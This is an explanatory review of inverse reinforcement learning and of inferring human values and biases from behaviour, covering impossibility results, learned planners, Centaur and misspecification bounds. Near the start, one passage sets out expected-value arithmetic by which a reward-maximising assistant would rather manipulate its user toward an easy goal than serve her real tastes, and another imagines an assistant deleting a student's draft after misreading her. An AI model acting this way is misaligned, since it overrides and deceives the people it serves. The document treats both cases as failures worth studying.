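Asking people what they want does not by itself fix the objective, because speaking is another action. Christiano's table of a person's behaviour already contains her answers to every question. An anti-rational planner could also produce those answers, by having her systematically say the opposite of what she wants. Assuming that people usually tell the truth about their preferences is reasonable, but it is also an assumption about the planner.

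Observing how a person reaches her decisions would provide information that isn't in her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. A player holds a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he has the other two tens, and he has been betting as though he does. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and she is acting sensibly under both.

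If she were a computer program, its code might settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. A brain has no named variables, so someone would have to establish which pattern of activity represents the chance of winning and which represents a wish to lose. With a human player, most people would watch a few more hands, especially any in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but only because people make so many normative assumptions.

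### When an assistant can change the behaviour

The ambiguity is more dangerous if the assistant can influence the person it is learning from. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, we can't tell from the purchase alone whether the product suits her tastes or the advertisement distorted her judgement without changing her tastes.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show why an assistant that maximises expected reward may prefer to manipulate the person it serves. Suppose serving her present tastes is worth 10 units. The assistant could instead choose a goal so easy to satisfy that it would be worth 1,000 units if it counted as her objective, and persuade her to pursue it. If the assistant thinks there is a 2% chance that this new goal counts, and persuading her does no net harm as judged by her original tastes, then persuading her has an expected value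 of at least 20 units, compared with 10 for serving those tastes.

They define an override of someone's reward function as an action that puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. This would classify the manipulation correctly if the assistant already had the right reward and planner. But the definition has no natural zero point: an assistant that could make her perfectly rational but doesn't would also be overriding her reward, and making her perfectly rational might itself mean taking control of her decisions. They acknowledge that the formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination.

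### Inferring values from other values

Most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour, because the occasion never arises. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he would strongly prefer not to find one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everyone values, such as health. He proposes that machines should likewise infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

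In his model, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of what happens with respect to $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't, based on the person's own beliefs. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is worth 12 units to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. An observer who sees her accept 5 units of inconvenience to be vaccinated can also work backwards and infer that avoiding flu is worth at least about 42 units to her. The observer can then predict that she will avoid a coughing colleague, even without having seen her do so.

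De Font-Reaulx warns that IRL could instead conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. This is the same kind of mistake as concluding that someone who takes the left corridor to get coffee likes the corridor itself. He proposes explicitly representing her beliefs about what leads to what. The paper has no experiments, so we don't know how well this works in practice.

Value-to-value inference addresses a different problem from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Its formula assumes that people value things in proportion to how much they expect those things to help, which is itself an assumption about the planner. Reversing the sign of every intrinsic value also reverses every value derived from them, and a Miriam who wanted flu and always acted against her own interests would still get vaccinated. So value-to-value inference can extend a correct interpretation to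 new outcomes, such as catastrophes nobody has experienced, but it would extend an incorrect one just as consistently.

De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and cites neuroscientific evidence that the brain computes expected values. If that is right, it gives some support to the idea that the shortest account of human behaviour contains something like a planner and a reward. Suppose a woman smokes only because she wrongly thinks it is harmless. He leaves open whether a machine should serve the value she has or the one she would have if she knew better, and the structure of her values doesn't determine which.

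### Predicting conduct in new conditions

Someone who only needs to predict what an agent will do next might not care what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict the agent because he starts with its complete policy, but real observers see behaviour only under some conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far such observations limit what an agent might do under other conditions. They make favourable assumptions: the agent knows the effects of its decisions under the observed conditions, it chooses what it expects to be best, and the observer can see the outcome it is trying to improve.

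In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and B for half of them. Each treatment works for a third of the remaining patients, so overall A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%. Doctors then want to use the system for people who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

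The training data don't determine whether the system will choose A, because they don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. These patients might all recover with A and not B, or with B and not A, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6 to A's advantage. The 40% who have this level naturally contribute 0.2, so A's total advantage in the system's world model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that are consistent with all the training data but lead to opposite choices for the new patients.

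Sometimes the data are enough to rule out B. If 80% of the training patients had this blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, they would contribute 0.4 and the others at worst −0.2, so the system would have to choose A. Here the observer can rule out B whenever that share is above two thirds. If the system ignores advantages below some threshold, the guaranteed advantage must exceed that threshold.

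Experiments that fix some of the variables narrow these ranges further. More environments help here because the observer knows the objective and assumes that the agent pursues it competently, so only the agent's beliefs about the world remain unknown. But if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule anything out.

Behaviour reveals even less about some of the agent's other beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if the outcome would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, the agent's behaviour only narrows the difference it expects between these two outcomes to a range of width 1 that always includes zero. Its behaviour can therefore never prove that it believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

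The limits widen when the observer doesn't know the agent's exact objective. Suppose the medical system is trying to improve health by its own measure. When the doctors' measure classes a patient as well, the system's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. Treatment A's advantage by the system's measure could then be as low as −0.64, instead of −0.4. If the observer can't assume any connection between the two measures, the lower limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour gives no information about which treatment the system will choose.

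## Simulated agents with unknown biases: learning the planner from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show the danger of assuming the wrong bias. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. She underestimated the work, but an observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. An assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could write it again. The paper tested whether a computer could learn both the bias and the reward from behaviour.

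### What the observer still has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out if the planner can be anything. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This excludes little by itself, because a single planner could contain a separate rule for every environment. They therefore also require the planner to be simple. In practice, they use one neural network for all environments and penalise large weights. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he couldn't formally define planning "the same" way. The assumption is also strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

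Even a simple, shared planner is consistent with the reversed explanation, in which the person minimises the negative of her true reward. Shah and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways, by assuming either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer has seen her perform some tasks in which her reward is known.

Known rewards are hard to obtain, but Filan suggested creating them by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning as one, so they are worth exactly twice as much to anyone who maximises expected utility. However, this assumes that people do maximise expected utility, and departures from it are among the biases the observer hopes to discover.

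### A planner with adjustable weights

To learn a planner by gradient descent, the observer needs one whose output changes smoothly with its settings. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate a standard planning algorithm. Value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the value of every state:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s'), \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a Q_{k+1}(s,a)$$

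On a grid, a walker can reach only neighbouring squares in one step. The network can therefore compute the sum by applying the same small set of weights around every square, then take the maximum over actions. These weights act as the transition probabilities, but training can make them differ from the true ones. For example, the weights for an overconfident walker could understate her chance of slipping sideways.

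The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns the probability of each action. In training, the observer can adjust the network's weights, the rewards, or both at once to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

A planner with a single weight θ shows why adjusting the planner and the reward together is risky. Suppose the office worker values coffee Δ units more than tea and chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta\Delta})$. She has coffee 73% of the time. The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to Δ is θ times the gap between the observed and predicted shares. If the observer starts with Δ = 0, the predicted share is 50% and the slope is 0.23θ. Following the slope raises Δ to 1 if θ is fixed at 1, so she seems to prefer coffee, but lowers Δ to −1 if θ is fixed at −1, so she seems to prefer tea. Both solutions fit perfectly, so the starting value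 of θ determines which one the observer reaches.

The observer can determine θ from a task with a known reward. If the observer has seen her choose a drink worth 2 units more to her than the alternative 88% of the time, θ must be about 1.

### Two ways to train it

The algorithm for known rewards has two steps:

1. Adjust the planner's weights until it reproduces the person's behaviour in the tasks with known rewards.
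2. Freeze the weights. In each remaining task, adjust the rewards until the planner reproduces her behaviour there.

The algorithm for a near-optimal person needs no known rewards, but starts with simulated behaviour:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, compute the best policies, and train the planner to imitate them.
2. Freeze the weights and find the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour.
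3. From this starting point, adjust the weights and the rewards together.

The second algorithm uses the assumption of near-optimality only to choose where the search begins, so how strongly the assumption constrains the answer depends on how long the last step runs and how large its adjustments are. Filan proposed penalising the planner for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that this seemed better, and said that starting from an optimal planner was just the first approach he had thought of.

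### Twelve simulated walkers

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on random grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares carried rewards or penalties, walls covered at most half of the grid, and moves sometimes failed and sent the walker sideways. There were six kinds of walker:

- an optimal planner;
- a naive discounter, like Alice;
- a sophisticated discounter, like Beth;
- an overconfident planner, who overestimates the chance of the most likely outcome and so walks too close to penalties;
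- an underconfident planner, who makes needlessly wide detours around them;
- a myopic planner, who looks only a short way ahead.

Each kind of walker came in a noise-free version and a version with Boltzmann noise. The observer saw 8,000 complete policies from one walker. The algorithm for known rewards received the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the other 1,000. The researchers then computed the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward that policy collected.

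They compared the two algorithms with planners that made a fixed assumption about the agent. These planners used the same network, trained only on optimal agents or only on Boltzmann agents, so that any difference would come from the assumption. They also tried an exact planner, which solves equations close to the soft Bellman equations without a learned network. The table shows results averaged over the six walkers of each type.

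| Planner used to infer the reward | Noise-free walkers | Noisy walkers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

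Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average, but most of this advantage came from handling noise. When the agents were noise-free, assuming they were optimal worked about as well as learning how they planned, even though five of the six were biased. When the agents were noisy, the learning algorithm that started from a near-optimal planner did only one point better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

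The two noisy discounters were the clearest case of learning a systematic bias. With known rewards, the observer recovered 98.5% of the reward from the naive one and 98.8% from the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. For the other ten walkers, starting from a near-optimal planner worked slightly better on average than knowing 7,000 rewards. Shah told Filan he had expected known rewards to help much more. The paper suggests that the algorithm with known rewards did worse because it didn't start from an optimal planner, which was a good starting point for most of the walkers.

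### What the approximate planner cost

With an optimal walker, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the networks learned by the two algorithms recovered 86.9% and 88.5%, so using a network lost about ten points. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for the noise-free walkers, where learning the bias gained less than half a point over assuming optimality, and the exact planner was about nine points ahead of either algorithm.

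The conclusion doesn't extend to the noisy walkers. The exact planner recovered 8.7% of the reward from a Boltzmann walker, compared with 90.7% for the network trained on Boltzmann agents. The paper reports no exact planner adapted to this noise, so it doesn't show whether the learned planners would also outperform one. Shah expected an exact Boltzmann model to do better than a network trained to imitate it.

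Part of the network's error probably came from its short planning horizon. It updated the values only ten times, and each update carries information about a reward roughly one square further, but a path around walls can be much longer than ten squares. Shah recalled that the horizon was too short to represent optimal planning exactly.

The exact planner's wrong assumptions also did little harm in this test. The planner recovered at least 96% of the reward from every noise-free walker except the myopic one, for which it recovered 87.5%. Shah explained that success depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. If a walker takes a strange route but still ends up there, an observer can find the square without understanding the route. Biases would matter more in tasks where they usually change where people end up, as Alice's did at the doughnut store.

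### The best predictions with almost none of the reward

The researchers also measured how well each method predicted the walkers' actions after the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same. For the optimal walker, the results were:

| Method | Actions predicted | True reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together, without the near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, from a near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
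| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted actions best recovered almost none of the reward. Rewards and penalties in these grids are roughly symmetric, so optimising a random reward would collect about zero on average. The 2.6% was also the same for all twelve walkers, which suggests that the inferred rewards were unrelated to how any of them behaved. The impossibility theorem leads us to expect this failure, and a researcher who checked only the predictions would have chosen this method.

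At the other extreme, the exact planner predicted actions little better than guessing among the five available, yet the rewards inferred with it were the most useful. Several actions are often equally good on a grid, which lowers every method's accuracy, but this can't explain why the ranking by accuracy was the reverse of the ranking by usefulness of the rewards.

All of the walkers were computer programs. Shah and colleagues call this a core limitation, though it gave them true rewards to check against. It also guaranteed that their first assumption held, because each program ran the same planning code on every map. The experiment could not test whether people plan consistently enough for the method to work. It would also be hard to watch a person perform 7,000 tasks with known rewards.

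By 2020, Shah doubted that the approach would matter for aligning advanced AI. He thought a Boltzmann model was often reasonable, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He expected a useful assistant to consult people, read what others had written and check its plans with the user. Filan guessed that inferring goals from demonstrations might make up a fifth of this, but Shah said he had imagined much less.

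### Learning rewards without a planner

If the approximate planner is the bottleneck, an observer who knows the rewards in the training tasks could leave it out, as Schwarzer and colleagues do. For each training task, their network receives recordings of behaviour and the true rewards of a sample of states, and it learns to predict the reward of any state from the recordings. It then predicts rewards in a new task from behaviour alone.

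They reran the 2019 experiment with 5,000 tasks for training and 2,000 for choosing the best version of the network. Their method came close to the maximum with every walker, and matched or beat the 2019 algorithm for known rewards in all twelve cases. They suspect the improvement came from not having to learn a planner and then search backwards through it, which would mean the walkers' behaviour already contained enough information to infer the rewards.

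Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predicted reward approaches the average reward among people who behave in the observed way. This average depends on the training tasks. Suppose half of the people in the training data who joined a gym and went home wanted to get fit, and the other half just liked being members. With the rewards given earlier, the network would learn a reward of 0 for joining, −8.5 for exercising and 15 for the benefits, and an assistant that maximised it would urge everyone to exercise. This is the best advice on average but wrong for half of them. If the training data contained only people who liked being members, the assistant would never urge anyone to exercise.

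A network trained on demonstrations with known rewards can learn to infer a demonstrator's goals even when the demonstrator acts against them. In one test, a simulated robot arm reached for the mirror image of its true goal. The network learned this relationship and inferred rewards that led to near-optimal behaviour, whereas assuming that the arm was near-optimal would have given the wrong goal. In a harder task, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 0 means no progress and 1 means that the object is at the goal throughout. Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

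The method needs a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. In a version of the object task with misleading demonstrations, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot might go, the robot sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward. The method also assumes that new people behave like those in the training data. The demonstrators were again simulated.

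Studies of real people have usually learned less of the planner from data. Kim and colleagues' road-crossing study learned a reward and part of the planner from the same participants, but the planner could vary only in how far ahead it planned. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses inverse planning to infer people's biases rather than their rewards.

### Ten million choices from psychology experiments

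Many psychology experiments tell participants exactly how they can earn points or money, so they could be a source of human behaviour with known rewards. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The tasks range from slot machines and lotteries to memory tests. The dataset describes each experiment as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which key she pressed.

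Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. They call the result Centaur.

In all but one of the experiments compared, Centaur predicted the behaviour of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur therefore typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama.

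Centaur also did better on some experiments outside the training data. One changed the story from spaceships to magic carpets, and another added a third slot machine to a familiar two-machine task. Centaur also predicted people's answers better than Llama in a test of logical reasoning, a kind of task the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

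Each of these predictions used the participant's real choices up to that point. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can do well on this test without behaving like a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with two slot machines and switches once, after the better machine stops paying. A rule that always predicts the previous choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, but it never switches when it plays on its own.

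In some simulations, Centaur had a similar problem. When Namazova and colleagues reversed the chances of winning after 50 rounds, it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid. On average it adapted less than the original Llama model, although it had predicted the choices better. The comparison data came from a simulated learner, so the test did not compare Centaur directly with people.

The researchers did use human data for a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur predicted individual choices well but didn't reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored and explored similarly to people in the same task. The two teams measured exploration differently, and a model can match people on one measure but not another. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, often because it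 kept following a rule after the rule had changed.

Other critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging Centaur's performance requires a close look at its training data.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result, that theories developed from simulated participants can generalise to people. AI agents developed theories of choice from 50 experiments, each with 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and the researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments. Centaur may therefore be useful for developing ideas even if it is not a reliable substitute for human participants.

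### Could Centaur help to infer what someone wants?

One of the lottery tasks in Psych-101 offers a choice between an 80% chance of 4 points and 3 points for certain. The risky lottery is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant in Binz and colleagues' example takes the 3 points. She may have misjudged the odds, or she may care about certainty. A helpful assistant would choose the lottery for her in the first case and the 3 points in the second. Centaur could predict her choice perfectly without distinguishing these explanations, because it is trained only to predict which key she presses.

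Centaur might still serve as the frozen planner in the 2019 algorithm for known rewards. Its input includes instructions that specify what the participant can earn, so an observer could write several versions with different payoffs and compare how probable the participant's choices are under each. The observer could then use Bayes' rule to rank the payoffs. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on predicting and simulating choices, but not on recovering hidden payoffs.

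A model's tendency to predict from earlier choices could undermine this method. If the model gives a 90% probability to whatever the person did last time, regardless of the payoffs, then her choices are equally probable under every version of the instructions, and the observer learns nothing about what she wants. To infer a reward, the observer needs a model whose predictions change with the payoffs as people's choices do. The observer would also have to assume that participants wanted the points, and that people plan in daily life as they do in experiments.

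Centaur can also help researchers build a planner they can inspect. In a case study, Binz and colleagues looked at people choosing between two products rated by four experts. They used another language model to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted mixture of the two considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Researchers can run an explicit rule like this with different goals and debate which parts of it are mistakes.

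Knowing where people make mistakes is risky, because a system that had learned when Alice gives in to doughnuts could route her past the store or away from it. Armstrong (2022) argues in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* that it is better for an AI system, however powerful or well aligned, to learn people's preferences, labelled as preferences, than their biases, labelled as biases. But the two are hard to learn separately, because an observer who treats eating the doughnut as a mistake has already inferred something about what Alice wants.

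## What a wrong model of the person costs

Every model of a person leaves something out. Steinhardt and Evans warn that even a slightly wrong model can lead an observer to infer a very wrong objective, and that the model's predictions may not reveal the mistake. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if small errors elsewhere make it wrong on two days, it will be less accurate than the first model. An observer who therefore chose the first model would expect her to carry on with the boring task even after a short cut to the goal appeared.

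### Nine days to write a paper

Steinhardt and Evans work through a case of procrastination. A woman has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which carries a penalty of 1 unit, or wait, which carries none. Finishing the paper brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day to write it.

Hyperbolic discounting explains this easily. Suppose R is 2.5, k is 1 and the reward arrives a day after she works. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts the paper off. She makes the same comparison each day until the ninth, when she can no longer postpone the work. She then writes the paper because 0.25 is better than nothing.

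An observer who takes her for a noisy maximiser will misread her waiting. Suppose he assumes β = 5 and thinks the paper is worth either 2.5 or 0.5 units to her. If it were worth 2.5, she would gain 1.5 by working today or tomorrow, so he would expect her to wait about half the time. If it were worth 0.5, working would lose her half a unit, so he would expect her to wait 92% of the time. After eight days of waiting, he puts the odds at 136 to 1 that the paper is worth only 0.5 to her. When she writes it on the ninth day, the odds fall only to 10 to 1.

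Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller version in which the observer also had to infer how noisy her choices were. After she had put off writing the paper for six days, the observer was very confident that it was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally wrote it, he attributed the whole sequence to noise, and his estimate of R returned to roughly its starting value. An observer whose model allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about the paper.

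Observers can also be wrong about what a person knows or remembers. If they don't realize that someone keeps forgetting her password, they might conclude that she wants to reset it every week. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person in the first example does when a shortcut appears. But they don't think better prediction would always be enough to show what someone values, because a person who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed may not value smoking.

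### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the inferred reward can be when the model of the person is nearly right. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log ratio of each action's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the person's actions. It is zero when the two probabilities match for every action.

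Their first answer is discouraging, and a variation on their example shows why. Someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. Her taste θ also lies between 0 and 1, and a setting $a$ has the reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so a low θ means that she likes low settings. The observer models her as a noisy maximiser with β = 1. His model is right except that, if θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than it predicts to choose a setting within a window around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. Even then she lands in the window only about 6 times in 10,000, so the model's KL divergence is tiny. But if the only choice he sees is 0.99, he will infer that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

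Hong and colleagues prove that such a person could exist for any task with continuous actions, any data and any limit on the model's error. The recorded actions are the ones she is most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof starts from the data and gives her a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. A second choice by the woman with the dial would almost certainly fall outside the window, so the researchers consider this case unlikely in practice.

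Their second result limits the error if the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at some minimum rate $c$. This prevents an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises from becoming more likely again as it rises further. If $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\tilde\pi$ the model and $\pi^*$ the person's policy, then

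$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\, E_s\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right]$$

With plenty of data, the wrong model fits better at $\tilde\theta$ than at $\theta^*$, but by no more than the KL divergence, because no model fits better on average than the true probabilities. The downward curve then limits how far $\tilde\theta$ can be from $\theta^*$. The curvature condition fails in some ordinary tasks. In one small grid, going up is the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

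The divergence in this bound compares the person with the model at her true reward, which an observer can't calculate from her behaviour. Suppose the office worker likes tea 1 unit more than coffee but uses the nearer coffee machine 90% of the time. A noisy-maximiser model can fit her behaviour perfectly by assuming that she prefers coffee. At her true reward, it predicts coffee only 27% of the time, and the divergence is 0.89. The bound then allows an error large enough to reverse her preference. It guarantees a small error only when the model is nearly right, and a strong habit makes the standard model badly wrong.

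Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. For someone who discounts by $\gamma^*$ when the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, this comes to 1,200. A divergence that large would mean that the model typically made her actions $e^{1200}$ times too improbable. The formula shows that a smaller bias gives a smaller bound, but it says little about the size of the actual error.

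The experiments were more encouraging. Simulated walkers crossed grids in which a distant goal was worth 3 units and a nearer stopping place was worth 1. Some walkers underestimated their chance of slipping and others undervalued the future, but in both cases small divergences from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The result was similar in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the landing pad's position from players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

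In a test with human data, the researchers trained one policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers used this policy as the demonstrator and gave the observer a series of models that mixed it with near-optimal play in different proportions. The closer the model came to the human policy, the more accurately the observer located the pad. However, the last model in the series was the demonstrator itself, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The observer also had to infer only one number, so the test excluded most of the ambiguities that make real objectives hard to recover.

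### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens with unlimited data. If the person's planner is $g$ and the observer's model of it is $f$, he ends up with a reward $R_h$ for which

$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is her true reward. The model tolerates the mistake if $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$ whatever she wants. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by shaping, by a positive scaling factor, and by changes to the rewards of possible next states that leave each action's average the same.

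They also prove a lemma that makes it much easier to find what a model tolerates. If $f$ gives an equivalent reward when it is correct, then $f$ tolerates $g$ exactly when $g$ changes the reward into an equivalent one and then applies $f$. The table gives the results for the standard models.

| Observer's model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the full ranking right |
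|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even without a mistake |
| Boltzmann, assuming perfect choices later | Any, if the person's most frequent actions in each state are exactly the best ones | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong β |

The two noisy models can lead to opposite conclusions from the same traffic. Suppose drivers choose between a left-hand road that later forks into two routes and a right-hand road that doesn't fork. Of 100 drivers, 60 go left and then split evenly, and 40 go right. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model implies that going left is better by log(60/40), or 0.41 units. The maximum-entropy model compares the three complete routes, which have 30, 30 and 40 drivers. Under that model, the right-hand route is better than either left-hand route by log(40/30), or 0.29 units. Both models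 fit the data perfectly, so an observer could pick the wrong one and recommend the worse road.

A wrong β does no harm in this analysis because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) confirms that, for the full ranking, maximum causal entropy tolerates a wrong weight on entropy (the equivalent of 1/β) but no other mistake. The result for the Boltzmann model is similar, so neither model can be relied on if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

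Suppose someone lends 100 units today for a repayment of 102 next year. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loan is worth −100 + 100.98 = 0.98 units to her. An observer who knows what the loan costs her, but assumes a factor of 0.97, can explain her choices only if the repayment is worth 104.1 units. An assistant that relied on this estimate might spend 103 units next year to secure a payment worth 102. If the loan were a thousand times larger, the same 0.02 error in the discount factor would make the error in the repayment a thousand times larger. A small error about probabilities can also have a large effect when the stakes are high.

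Treating rewards as either equivalent or not hides the difference between small and large errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two rewards. The method replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and by changes that leave each action's average reward the same. It then scales the two replacement rewards to length 1 and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if the rankings are opposite. If coffee, tea and juice have rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for one person and 3, 0 and 2 for another, the distance is about 0.65, although both people like coffee best.

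One objection to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used is that it doesn't track whether two preferences rank the options the same way. On that measure, liking coffee 0.01 units more than tea is very close to liking tea 0.01 units more than coffee, though the preferences are opposite. Liking coffee 1 unit more than tea is far from liking it 100 units more, though the ranking is the same.

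Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors by their own measure. If the office worker likes coffee 0.01 units more than tea and β = 1, she takes coffee 50.25% of the time. A quirk that lowers this to 49.75% reverses the inferred preference and produces the largest error possible on their measure. But if an assistant then brings her tea, she loses only 0.01 units per drink. Hong and colleagues' measure treats this as a small error, which seems right for a single drink. A system that applied the reversed preference to very many decisions could still do considerable harm.

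### Why overestimating β does more harm

A wrong β can matter a great deal when data are limited, because β determines how confident the observer becomes. Suppose the office worker values her favourite drink at 1 unit and the other at 0, and would get 0.8 from a hot chocolate. Over five mornings she has tea three times and coffee twice. With β = 1, the observer is 73% confident that she prefers tea, so the hot chocolate is the better choice. With β = 10, the same choices give odds of about 22,000 to 1 that she prefers tea, so he brings her tea. If she prefers coffee, she gets 0 instead of 0.8.

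Underestimating β does less harm in this example. If she has coffee five times in a row, an observer who assumes β = 1 is 99% confident and brings her coffee. One who assumes β = 0.1 is only 62% confident and brings hot chocolate, which loses her 0.2 units.

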